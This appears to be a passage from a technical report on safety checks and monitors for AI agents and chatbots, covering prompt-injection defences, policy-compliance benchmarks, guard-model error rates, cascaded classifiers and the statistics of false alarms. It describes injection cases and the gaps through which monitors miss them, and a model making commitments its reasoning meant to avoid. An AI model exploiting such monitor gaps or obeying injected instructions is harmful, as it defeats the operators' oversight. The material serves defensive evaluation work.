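A check has to follow the values from one call to the next to recognise the refund. T7 came from the second call, and the amount and card in T7 came from the first. The transfer therefore returns a customer's payment to the card that made it. If the assistant had taken the amount and card from a supplier's invoice, the second and third calls could look the same without breaking the rule. The check also has to finish before the third call runs, because the shop may not be able to get the money back afterwards.

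### Dependency between steps

These links are dependencies in the sense used in program analysis, not the grammatical links between words in a dependency parse. A step depends on any other step that affects what it does. In a data dependency, one step supplies a value that another uses, as the second call supplies T7 to the third. In a control dependency, one thing determines whether another happens. The draft transfer has a control dependency on the customer's request for money back, because the request led the assistant to write the draft.

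*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that graphs both kinds of dependency to stop prompt injections in the material an AI agent reads. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a reminder to an event's attendees. The agent looks up their email addresses and then calls the email tool. The graph has a control dependency from the user's request to the choice of tool, and a data dependency from the lookup to the tool's "receiver" field.

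In an ordinary program, an analyst can find such links in the code. An agent decides what to do in natural language, so AgentArmor uses a language model to infer which earlier messages and results led to each call. It then gives every item a confidentiality level and a trust level. A value that comes from several sources gets the highest confidentiality level and the lowest trust level among them. AgentArmor stops the agent if untrusted material affects something that requires trust, or if confidential material is about to go somewhere less protected.

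The researchers tested AgentArmor on simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel. With GPT-4o, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85% and 8%. The defence took about 21 seconds per run, mostly to build the graph.

AgentArmor caught only 40% of attacks in which the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a text and an attacker had added their own instructions to it. The graph correctly linked the agent's action to the user's request, so the action looked legitimate. A shop could have the same problem if an employee told the assistant to "deal with everything in this email thread" and a customer had written "refund all my orders" in it.

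A check also has to track the original source of a value. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a case where text from a web page passes through a summarising tool before reaching a sensitive action. A monitor that records only the latest source treats the summary as trusted tool output. The paper's system keeps the web page in the list of origins and blocks the action.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes content that appears in a later action from content that only affects the decision to take it. For example, if a customer falsely writes "Your manager has already approved this", the assistant might call `send(T7)`, which contains none of the customer's words. A check that traced only copied values would miss the customer's influence on the call.

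Developers can look for some risky links before an agent runs. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds dependency graphs from an agent program's source code. Such a graph could show that a customer's message can reach the payment tool, but the shop would need the record of a particular run to know whether it did.

### When every step passes its own check

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes cases in which every step follows its own rule but the series breaks the policy. In one, a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is under $100, but together they cost $270. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't catch this, because the daily total isn't part of any one purchase.

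In another example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, and the account passes. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the check does not run again. A shop could make the same mistake if a manager approved a $40 refund and a later step added $15 for postage.

The remedy in both cases is to recalculate the total from the original records just before the final action. Kurady and colleagues accept that moving the check to the end is enough when only one amount matters, but argue that it fails when a workflow has several limits and the amounts become final at different times. They propose a design but do not test it, and they list ways it could fail, such as deleted records or a customer who uses two accounts. If one language model decides whether a rule applies and a similar model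 checks the decision, both may make the same mistake.

Checking every step separately causes more false alarms. In one set of agent tasks in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), recorded runs averaged about 15 calls. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls, and its errors were independent, it would flag 14% of harmless runs of that length. At 2%, it would flag 26%. *AgentPolicyForge* reduces the problem by having the same model review each suspected violation again before it flags the run.

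### Judging a record of actions against a policy

A check can instead read the full record together with the rule. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench to test this. Each of its 59,997 examples pairs a rule with a list of actions that an AI agent took on a website, such as "Click button 'View Order'". The model has to classify the actions as following or breaking the rule. In one illustration, a shopping agent completes its task but buys more than one cake and spends over $200 in total, both of which the policy forbids.

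The researchers started with 733 records. GPT-4o proposed rules for them, which people then refined. Another language model labelled most of the pairs, following human-labelled examples. Violations make up 42.4% of the benchmark, so the accuracy would be 42.4% for a program that flagged everything and 57.6% for one that flagged nothing.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.6% |
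| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.5% |

The general safety guards were useless here. Llama Guard 3 scored like a program that flags almost everything, and Llama Guard 2 scored like one that flags almost nothing. Their developers trained them to recognise harmful content, but a prohibited action, such as buying a second cake, can be harmless.

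PolicyGuard-4B, which is unrelated to Fujitsu's PolicyGuard, is a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the benchmark. Training raised accuracy by 21 points, to about the level of much larger models. It also carried over well to new kinds of website. When the researchers left one kind out of the training data, accuracy averaged 90.8% on that kind and 93.3% on the familiar ones.

Small differences among the best models mean little, because people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the benchmark only 89.8% of the time. Many of the rules concern website details, such as filling in required fields before submitting a form, and are easier to check than an implied promise.

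About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. If the test set has the same proportion of violations as the whole benchmark, the model missed roughly a fifth of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless records. Its error rate was 10.0% on records with more than nine steps and 8.4% on shorter ones. The researchers suggest that cumulative limits become harder to track as a record grows.

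Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could detect a violation early. They cut violating records, which averaged about nine steps, to the first one to five steps and labelled them again. PolicyGuard-4B was right 91.0% of the time after one step but only 81.9% after five. The researchers explain the drop by saying that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading, while later preparatory steps add noise.

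A simpler explanation is that few agents break a rule with their first action, so a model that nearly always answers "no violation" should do well on one-step records and worse on longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B, which caught few violations in the full records, shows this pattern, scoring 90.9% after one step and 56.9% after five. The results are therefore weak evidence that models can predict violations.

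In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B checked each action before the agent took it and blocked 72% of those that broke a rule. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. After a block, the agent still had to find a permitted way to finish the task, and it usually didn't.

### False alarms on concrete plans

A list of concrete steps can also look more dangerous than the request behind it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated home to test safety checks for AI agents that control robots. Some checks read the user's instruction before the agent made a plan (the perception stage), and others examined the agent's proposed list of actions (the planning stage).

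The researchers gave the agent 300 safe household tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the plans, a text-only Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.68% of the tasks at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. With GPT-4o, the figures were 2.68% and 21.67%. Another guard model, EMBGuard, showed a smaller increase with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 18.06% to 26.76%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that plans contain action verbs that seem riskier out of context, though they didn't test this. An instruction to make a sandwich sounds harmless, but the plan might include "pick up knife" and "slice". Other checks on concrete actions raised few false alarms. RoboGuard, which tests plans against explicit safety rules, stopped 3.34% of safe tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, stopped 3.68%. The false alarms therefore seem to come from how the guard models evaluate plans,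 not just from checking at a later stage.

Giving the guard models a picture of the room reduced their false alarms. At the planning stage with GPT-4o, Llama Guard's false-alarm rate fell from 21.67% to 11.71%. The agent completed 57.9% of the safe tasks, up from 53.0% without the picture, but still below the 64.8% it completed without any check. For the refund rule, the comparable context would be the order record and the customer's request. A check that received only `draft_transfer($40, card ending in 1881)` might block an ordinary payment to a supplier.

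### Who reads the reply

A reply can also imply different things to different readers. "The $40 will be back on the card by Friday" reports a decision when a staff member has asked about a refund that a manager approved, but it is a promise when a customer has asked for money back. The check therefore needs information about who the reader is.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, give a more serious example. A child asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. If the chatbot only explains volcanoes, she may take that to mean that what happened to her doesn't matter, even though the same answer would be fine for almost any other reader.

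Egal and Taskin examined 17 published sets of safety categories, including those behind several commercial filters and guard models. Of the 144 categories with clear enough definitions, 104 describe what the model writes and 25 describe what the user intends. The other 15 concern the user's own situation or the effect on the user, and none covers a user who reveals that someone else is hurting them. A check based on these categories would not flag the volcano answer.

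The researchers also sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child asked how to keep a friend's abuse secret, but none recognised it adequately when the child mentioned her own injury while asking for homework help. The test was small and can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies. The two researchers also initially agreed on only 24 of the 30 scores.

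Adding a category would not be enough. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive check would flag many ordinary complaints. Most output checks block flagged answers, which would leave a child who had just disclosed abuse without a reply.

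## The error rates a usable check would need

A check for violations of the refund rule has the same problem with false alarms as a check for disclosures of abuse. If the shop's assistant seldom breaks the rule, even a check with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct flags.

### Precision when violations are rare

Let $r$ be the check's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $b$ the base rate. Violations make up a share $b$ of all outputs, and the check catches $rb$. Harmless outputs make up the other $1-b$, and the check wrongly flags $f(1-b)$. Precision is the catches divided by all the flags:

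$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose the assistant writes a million outputs and 100 of them break the refund rule, a base rate of 0.01%. Here is what two sets of error rates from earlier in the report would produce:

| Source of the rates | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phishing study | 65.0% | 16.3% | 65 | 163,000 | 0.04% |
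| WHYPER | 81.5% | 1.4% | 82 | 14,000 | 0.6% |

These rates come from emails and app descriptions, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how either method would perform on a shop's messages. In the original tests, where the base rates were far higher, the same error rates gave precisions of 80% and 83%.

Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate needed for a chosen precision $P$:

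$$f = \frac{rb(1-P)}{P(1-b)}$$

At 80% recall, the check catches 80 of the 100 violations. For half of all flags to be correct, it can raise only 80 false alarms among 999,900 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. If only one flag in ten needs to be correct, the rate can be 0.072%. Improving recall helps much less than reducing false positives. With WHYPER's false-positive rate, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 0.57% to 0.71%.

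Base rates this low do occur. OpenAI simulated 50,319 coding tasks from its staff's use to see how its GPT-6 Sol model would behave. Its monitor flagged 42 of them, or 0.083%, for actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor's false-positive rate on these tasks was therefore at most about 0.083%, even if every flag was wrong. But a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce about 25 of the 42 flags, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of violations.

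### The cost of a false alarm

The precision a shop needs depends on what it does with a flagged output. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is a violation, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the output has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and passing it has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)C_F < pC_M$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

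If a false alarm costs as much as a miss, the shop should block any answer with more than a 50% chance of being a violation. For most shops the threshold would be much lower. Suppose a promise the check misses costs $40, because the shop honours it, and blocking a harmless answer costs $2, because the customer phones instead. The threshold is then 2/42, or 4.8%.

If the shop instead sends the answer to a member of staff, it pays for the review whether or not the answer is a violation. If a review costs 50 cents, it is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 0.50/40, or 1.25%. A warning such as "Only our staff can approve refunds" is cheaper, but some customers will ignore it. If an unnecessary warning costs 5 cents in annoyance and a necessary one prevents half the loss, the threshold is 0.05/20.05, or 0.25%.

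For a check that returns only yes or no, precision takes the place of $p$. These are the highest false-positive rates at which each response would break even, with 80% recall and the same 100 violations in a million outputs (the costs are invented):

| Response to a flag | Minimum precision | Highest false-positive rate | False alarms per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | 4.8% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
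| Send it to staff | 1.25% | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| Add a warning | 0.25% | 3.2% | 32,000 |

A check with WHYPER's rates would be accurate enough for warnings but not for the other two responses. A check with the phishing program's rates would lose money on all three. Reviewing 6,400 answers at one minute each would also take more than 100 hours, and a reviewer who finds only one violation in every 80 answers may start approving answers out of habit.

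A shop could also replace a flagged answer with a safe one, such as "A colleague will check whether we can refund you". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did something similar when it launched its Fable 5 model, blocking almost all biology questions and sending them to a less capable model, Opus 5. It knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Under the cost rule, $C_M$ was so large that even a tiny probability of harm justified a flag, and the substitute answer kept $C_F$ down.

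In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the check and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful and risky research questions, but it gave no miss rate. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions like the earlier false alarms.

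### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, and a check's score may not be one. Even a score that matches the share of violations in a test will be too high in live traffic if the test contained far more violations. If violations and harmless outputs otherwise look the same in both places, the correction is

$$\text{live odds} = \text{test odds} \times \frac{b_{\text{live}}/(1-b_{\text{live}})}{b_{\text{test}}/(1-b_{\text{test}})}$$

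Suppose a check gives output B a 0.99 probability of being a violation, based on a test in which half the outputs were violations. If only one in 10,000 live outputs is a violation, the odds fall from 99 to 1 in the test to 99 to 9,999 in live use, a probability of about 1%. Under the invented costs above, the shop should add a warning to B instead of blocking it or sending it to staff, although it would block B if it took the 0.99 at face value.

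### Cheap checks that call expensive ones

A cascade runs a lightweight check on every output and a more accurate, compute-intensive check on those the first one flags. The first stage doesn't block anything itself, so its false alarms only add some computation and perhaps a short delay. It can therefore use a low threshold and catch more violations.

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of violations and flags 5% of harmless outputs. Of the outputs it receives, the second stage flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless ones (again, the rates are invented):

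| | Violations | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Sent to the second stage | 95 | 49,995 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 86 | 500 |

The rates multiply, giving the cascade a recall of about 86% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Its precision is about 15%, high enough for blocking under the invented costs, and the expensive model reads only 5% of the outputs. But the second stage cannot recover the five violations that the first stage missed. The harmless outputs it receives are also harder to classify than usual, because the first stage has already flagged them as suspicious. A developer who measured the second stage's false-positive rate on ordinary outputs and multiplied the two rates would probably underestimate the cascade's false-positive rate.

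Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the user's message and the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
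| A smaller check, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A check on internal states, then a larger one | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third system, the smaller model cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost per exchange was therefore $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1$, or 43% of the cost of using the larger model for everything. The smaller model accounted for 77% of that, so making it cheaper was the obvious next step.

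The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The final decision combines both scores:

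$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Using both scores worked better than using either alone. The probe and the separate model also ranked examples less similarly than two separate models did, so one could more often correct the other's mistakes.

A probe that scores every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a long answer. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, much as AERIC's monitor smooths its scores. They also heavily penalized confident alarms on harmless exchanges, since a single alarm can stop the whole answer.

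The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment that began on 1 December 2025. The system made decisions on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting what users saw. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement. The original figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer queries than that version and used about a twenty-eighth of the compute.

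In the refund example, a check with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and 80% recall would produce 80 correct flags and 500 false alarms, so about 14% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about six times lower. A refund check might also struggle to match 0.05%, because a shop's assistant routinely writes about payments, cards and delivery dates, whereas few conversations resemble requests for help with weapons.

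The same rate causes more trouble when an AI agent takes many steps. If a check examines 200 steps independently and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, the share of harmless runs it interrupts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{200} = 9.5\%$$

To interrupt only 1% of runs, the check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per step. But errors tend to cluster, because a run that contains one confusing step often contains several like it. The check would then interrupt fewer runs but raise more false alarms in each run it interrupts.

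OpenAI described a similar two-stage design in its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 models and kept the same safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. For higher-risk uses of two of the three GPT-5.6 models, signs of danger in the model's internal states can also pause an answer while another check determines whether it can continue.

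The whole GPT-5.6 system had a recall of 94.8% on biology and 80.6% on cybersecurity. OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult and included many borderline cases, so recall on ordinary violations could be higher. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate with these figures, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

### Guard models on a balanced test

Guard models that anyone can download have much higher error rates in published tests. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 answers to harmful and harmless requests in English and Chinese. The answers came from two ordinary chatbot models and two edited versions that seldom refuse, so 45% of them were unsafe.

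The average F1 was 70.5%. Flagging every answer would have scored about 62%, and four of the guard models did worse than that. These are the results for ten of the 18:

| Guard model | F1 | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.1% | Fairly balanced |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 81.4% | Misses |
| NemotronGuard | 80.8% | Misses |
| WildGuard | 69.9% | Misses |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.0% | Misses |
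| Llama Guard 2 | 63.4% | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9% | Misses |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.9% | False alarms |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 50.4% | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 1 | 34.7% | Misses |

YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best of the 18, missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Its precision was 83% only because nearly half the answers were unsafe. At the same error rates, on a million outputs with 100 violations, it would catch 89 violations and flag about 148,000 safe outputs, a precision of 0.06%.

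Staff reviewing those flags would get little help from a guard model's explanations. Wu and colleagues compared the words that three of the guards gave as evidence with the words marked in the labels. The highest overlap score was 13.7%, so a reviewer would usually have to read the whole answer to find the problem.

The mix of answers in the test may explain much of the false-alarm rate. The test used many requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, and even a safe answer to such a request can look suspicious. A shop's ordinary messages might cause fewer false alarms. At the invented costs, though, the rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold before the shop could use the check to block answers.

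### Training on harmless uses of dangerous words

Training on the right examples can sharply reduce false alarms. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) worked on a check for users' questions, many of them about Chinese law. People with legitimate legal questions often use the same terms as people planning an offence. For example, someone might ask whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime. Such a question is the counterpart of C.

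The test had 238 harmless questions and 369 violations. Before training on this kind of question, a model with 322 million parameters wrongly flagged 85 of the harmless ones, or 35.7%. After training, it flagged one, or 0.42%, and missed six violations, or 1.6%. An older method based on word statistics flagged 14 harmless questions and missed 14 violations.

Chen also tested how strongly keywords affected the model. When he kept the sensitive words and changed the rest of the question, the untrained model still rated the risk above 0.88. The trained model rated harmless questions at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992. Adding terms from criminal law to neutral questions raised the untrained model's false alarms by 84.2% but hardly affected the trained model.

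The model improved mainly on the kind of question in its training data. On 1,406 safe questions from a broader Chinese benchmark, the trained model wrongly flagged 27.0%, slightly more than before training. Adding 458 general examples to the training data reduced this to 19.8%. A shop could probably train a check to accept sentences like C, but it should measure the false-positive rate again when the assistant starts answering a new kind of question.

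### What a test can prove

A result of one false alarm in 238 doesn't establish a rate of 0.42%. The standard way to show the uncertainty is a confidence interval, and the Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near zero. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ samples, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

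where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 1/238$ and $n = 238$, the limits are 0.07% and 2.34%. On a million outputs, that could mean 700 false alarms or 23,000. Under the invented costs, the lower figure would allow the shop to block flagged answers, and the higher one would justify only warnings.

A test with no false alarms leaves uncertainty too. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent harmless samples is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

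$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Chen ran a small live test of a cascade in which a fast model decided the cases it was at least 70% sure about and left the rest to the trained model. It raised no false alarms on 48 harmless questions. The upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is about 6%, so the reported rate of 0.00% is weak evidence that the true rate is near zero. In a larger offline test with the same threshold, the cascade wrongly flagged 2.5% of 238 harmless questions. A check with that rate would have about a 29% chance of raising no false alarms on 48 questions.

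To show that a check's false alarm rate is below 0.008%, a developer needs to run it on about 37,500 harmless samples (3/0.00008) without a false alarm. One false alarm would raise the number needed to about 59,000. The check's true rate must be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A check with a true rate of 0.008% would get through 37,500 samples without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.002% would do so only about 47% of the time.

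The samples need to be independent and resemble live traffic. Filling ten templates with different names and prices could produce 37,500 messages, but a check that handled one message correctly would probably handle most others from the same template too. The test would be closer to one with ten samples.

A team can measure false alarms on 37,500 live outputs by running the check in shadow mode and reading only the outputs it flags. At one violation in 10,000, only about four of the 37,500 outputs would be violations, so the team can use the total as the denominator of the false-alarm rate instead of counting the outputs without violations.

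### Finding the misses

Misses are much harder to count, because they are among the outputs the check passed. If the refund check has 80% recall, it passes 20 violations in a million outputs. Someone who read 10,000 of the passed outputs, chosen at random, would find 0.2 misses on average and have an 82% chance of finding none. If the check caught nothing, the reader would still have a 37% chance of finding none, so reading 10,000 outputs is barely enough to distinguish the two cases.

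The shop can improve its chances of finding misses by reading more of the passed outputs that seem risky, such as those that score just below the threshold or mention money. It then has to weight the results. If staff read one in ten of the risky outputs and one in a thousand of the rest, each miss they find counts as ten in the first group and a thousand in the second. A thousand is ten times the total number of violations in the example, so a single miss in the second group could change the estimate completely.

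Customers who complain about a refund that never arrived will reveal some misses. But many won't complain, and the shop may pay those who do without recording why they expected the money.

Most developers measure misses on examples they have collected or written. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one such test, which contains high-risk biology prompts that a model should refuse and benign ones that it should answer. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat its final cascade, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Both methods can find gaps, but neither measures the share of real violations that a check misses, because real users may phrase things differently.

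Even a large test can contain very few violations of one kind. OpenAI tested whether a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning could detect promises to keep working after the conversation, which the model could not keep. GPT-5.6 Sol made so few of these promises that each result was based on two to five cases. In those cases, the model often planned in its reasoning to avoid such a promise but still made a subtle commitment in its answer, much as B does. A monitor that caught five out of five such promises could still have a true miss rate of 45%, since a monitor with that miss rate would catch all five 5% of the time.

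Sampling live traffic can't reveal misses in traffic that a company doesn't record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there without these checks. A refusal or miss rate measured on Anthropic's other traffic would not include those exchanges.

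### When people disagree about the right answer

Every measured error rate also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose a shop has 37,500 outputs labelled harmless and 0.1% of the labels are wrong. A perfect check would correctly flag the 38 or so mislabelled outputs, but the shop would count them as false positives. It would record a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than twelve times the 0.008% it was trying to show.

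Error rates in published labels are probably higher than that. Two people labelled each question in Chen's dataset, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.91, which is usually considered excellent. If the whole dataset had the same share of violations as the test set, they disagreed on roughly 4% of the questions, ten times the trained model's false-positive rate. A third person settled the disagreements, which should have removed many mistakes but could not have made borderline questions clear.

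In TRACE, three language models voted on each label, and people labelled only the cases where no model on the winning side had quoted its evidence accurately. If TRACE's labels are about as reliable as SafePyramid's, which experts agreed with more than 90% of the time, label errors could account for a substantial part of the best guard's 10.6% miss rate. A guard could also get credit for sharing a labelling model's mistakes. One of TRACE's three labelling models is a Qwen model, and several of the highest-scoring guards are built on Qwen models, although those guards may simply be better.

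Implied promises will cause more disagreement than explicit ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million outputs are vague reassurances such as "Customers in your position are usually happy with how things turn out". If one person counts a tenth of these as promises and another counts none, the first will find 1,100 violations and the second 100. They would report very different recall and precision for the same check.

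The shop can reduce such disagreements by writing down how to treat common borderline phrases and having several people label each test output. It can also report the error rates with and without the outputs the labelers still disagree about. Staff should not recheck only the labels that differ from the check's decisions, because they would fix the wrong labels that make the check look worse than it is and miss those that make it look better.
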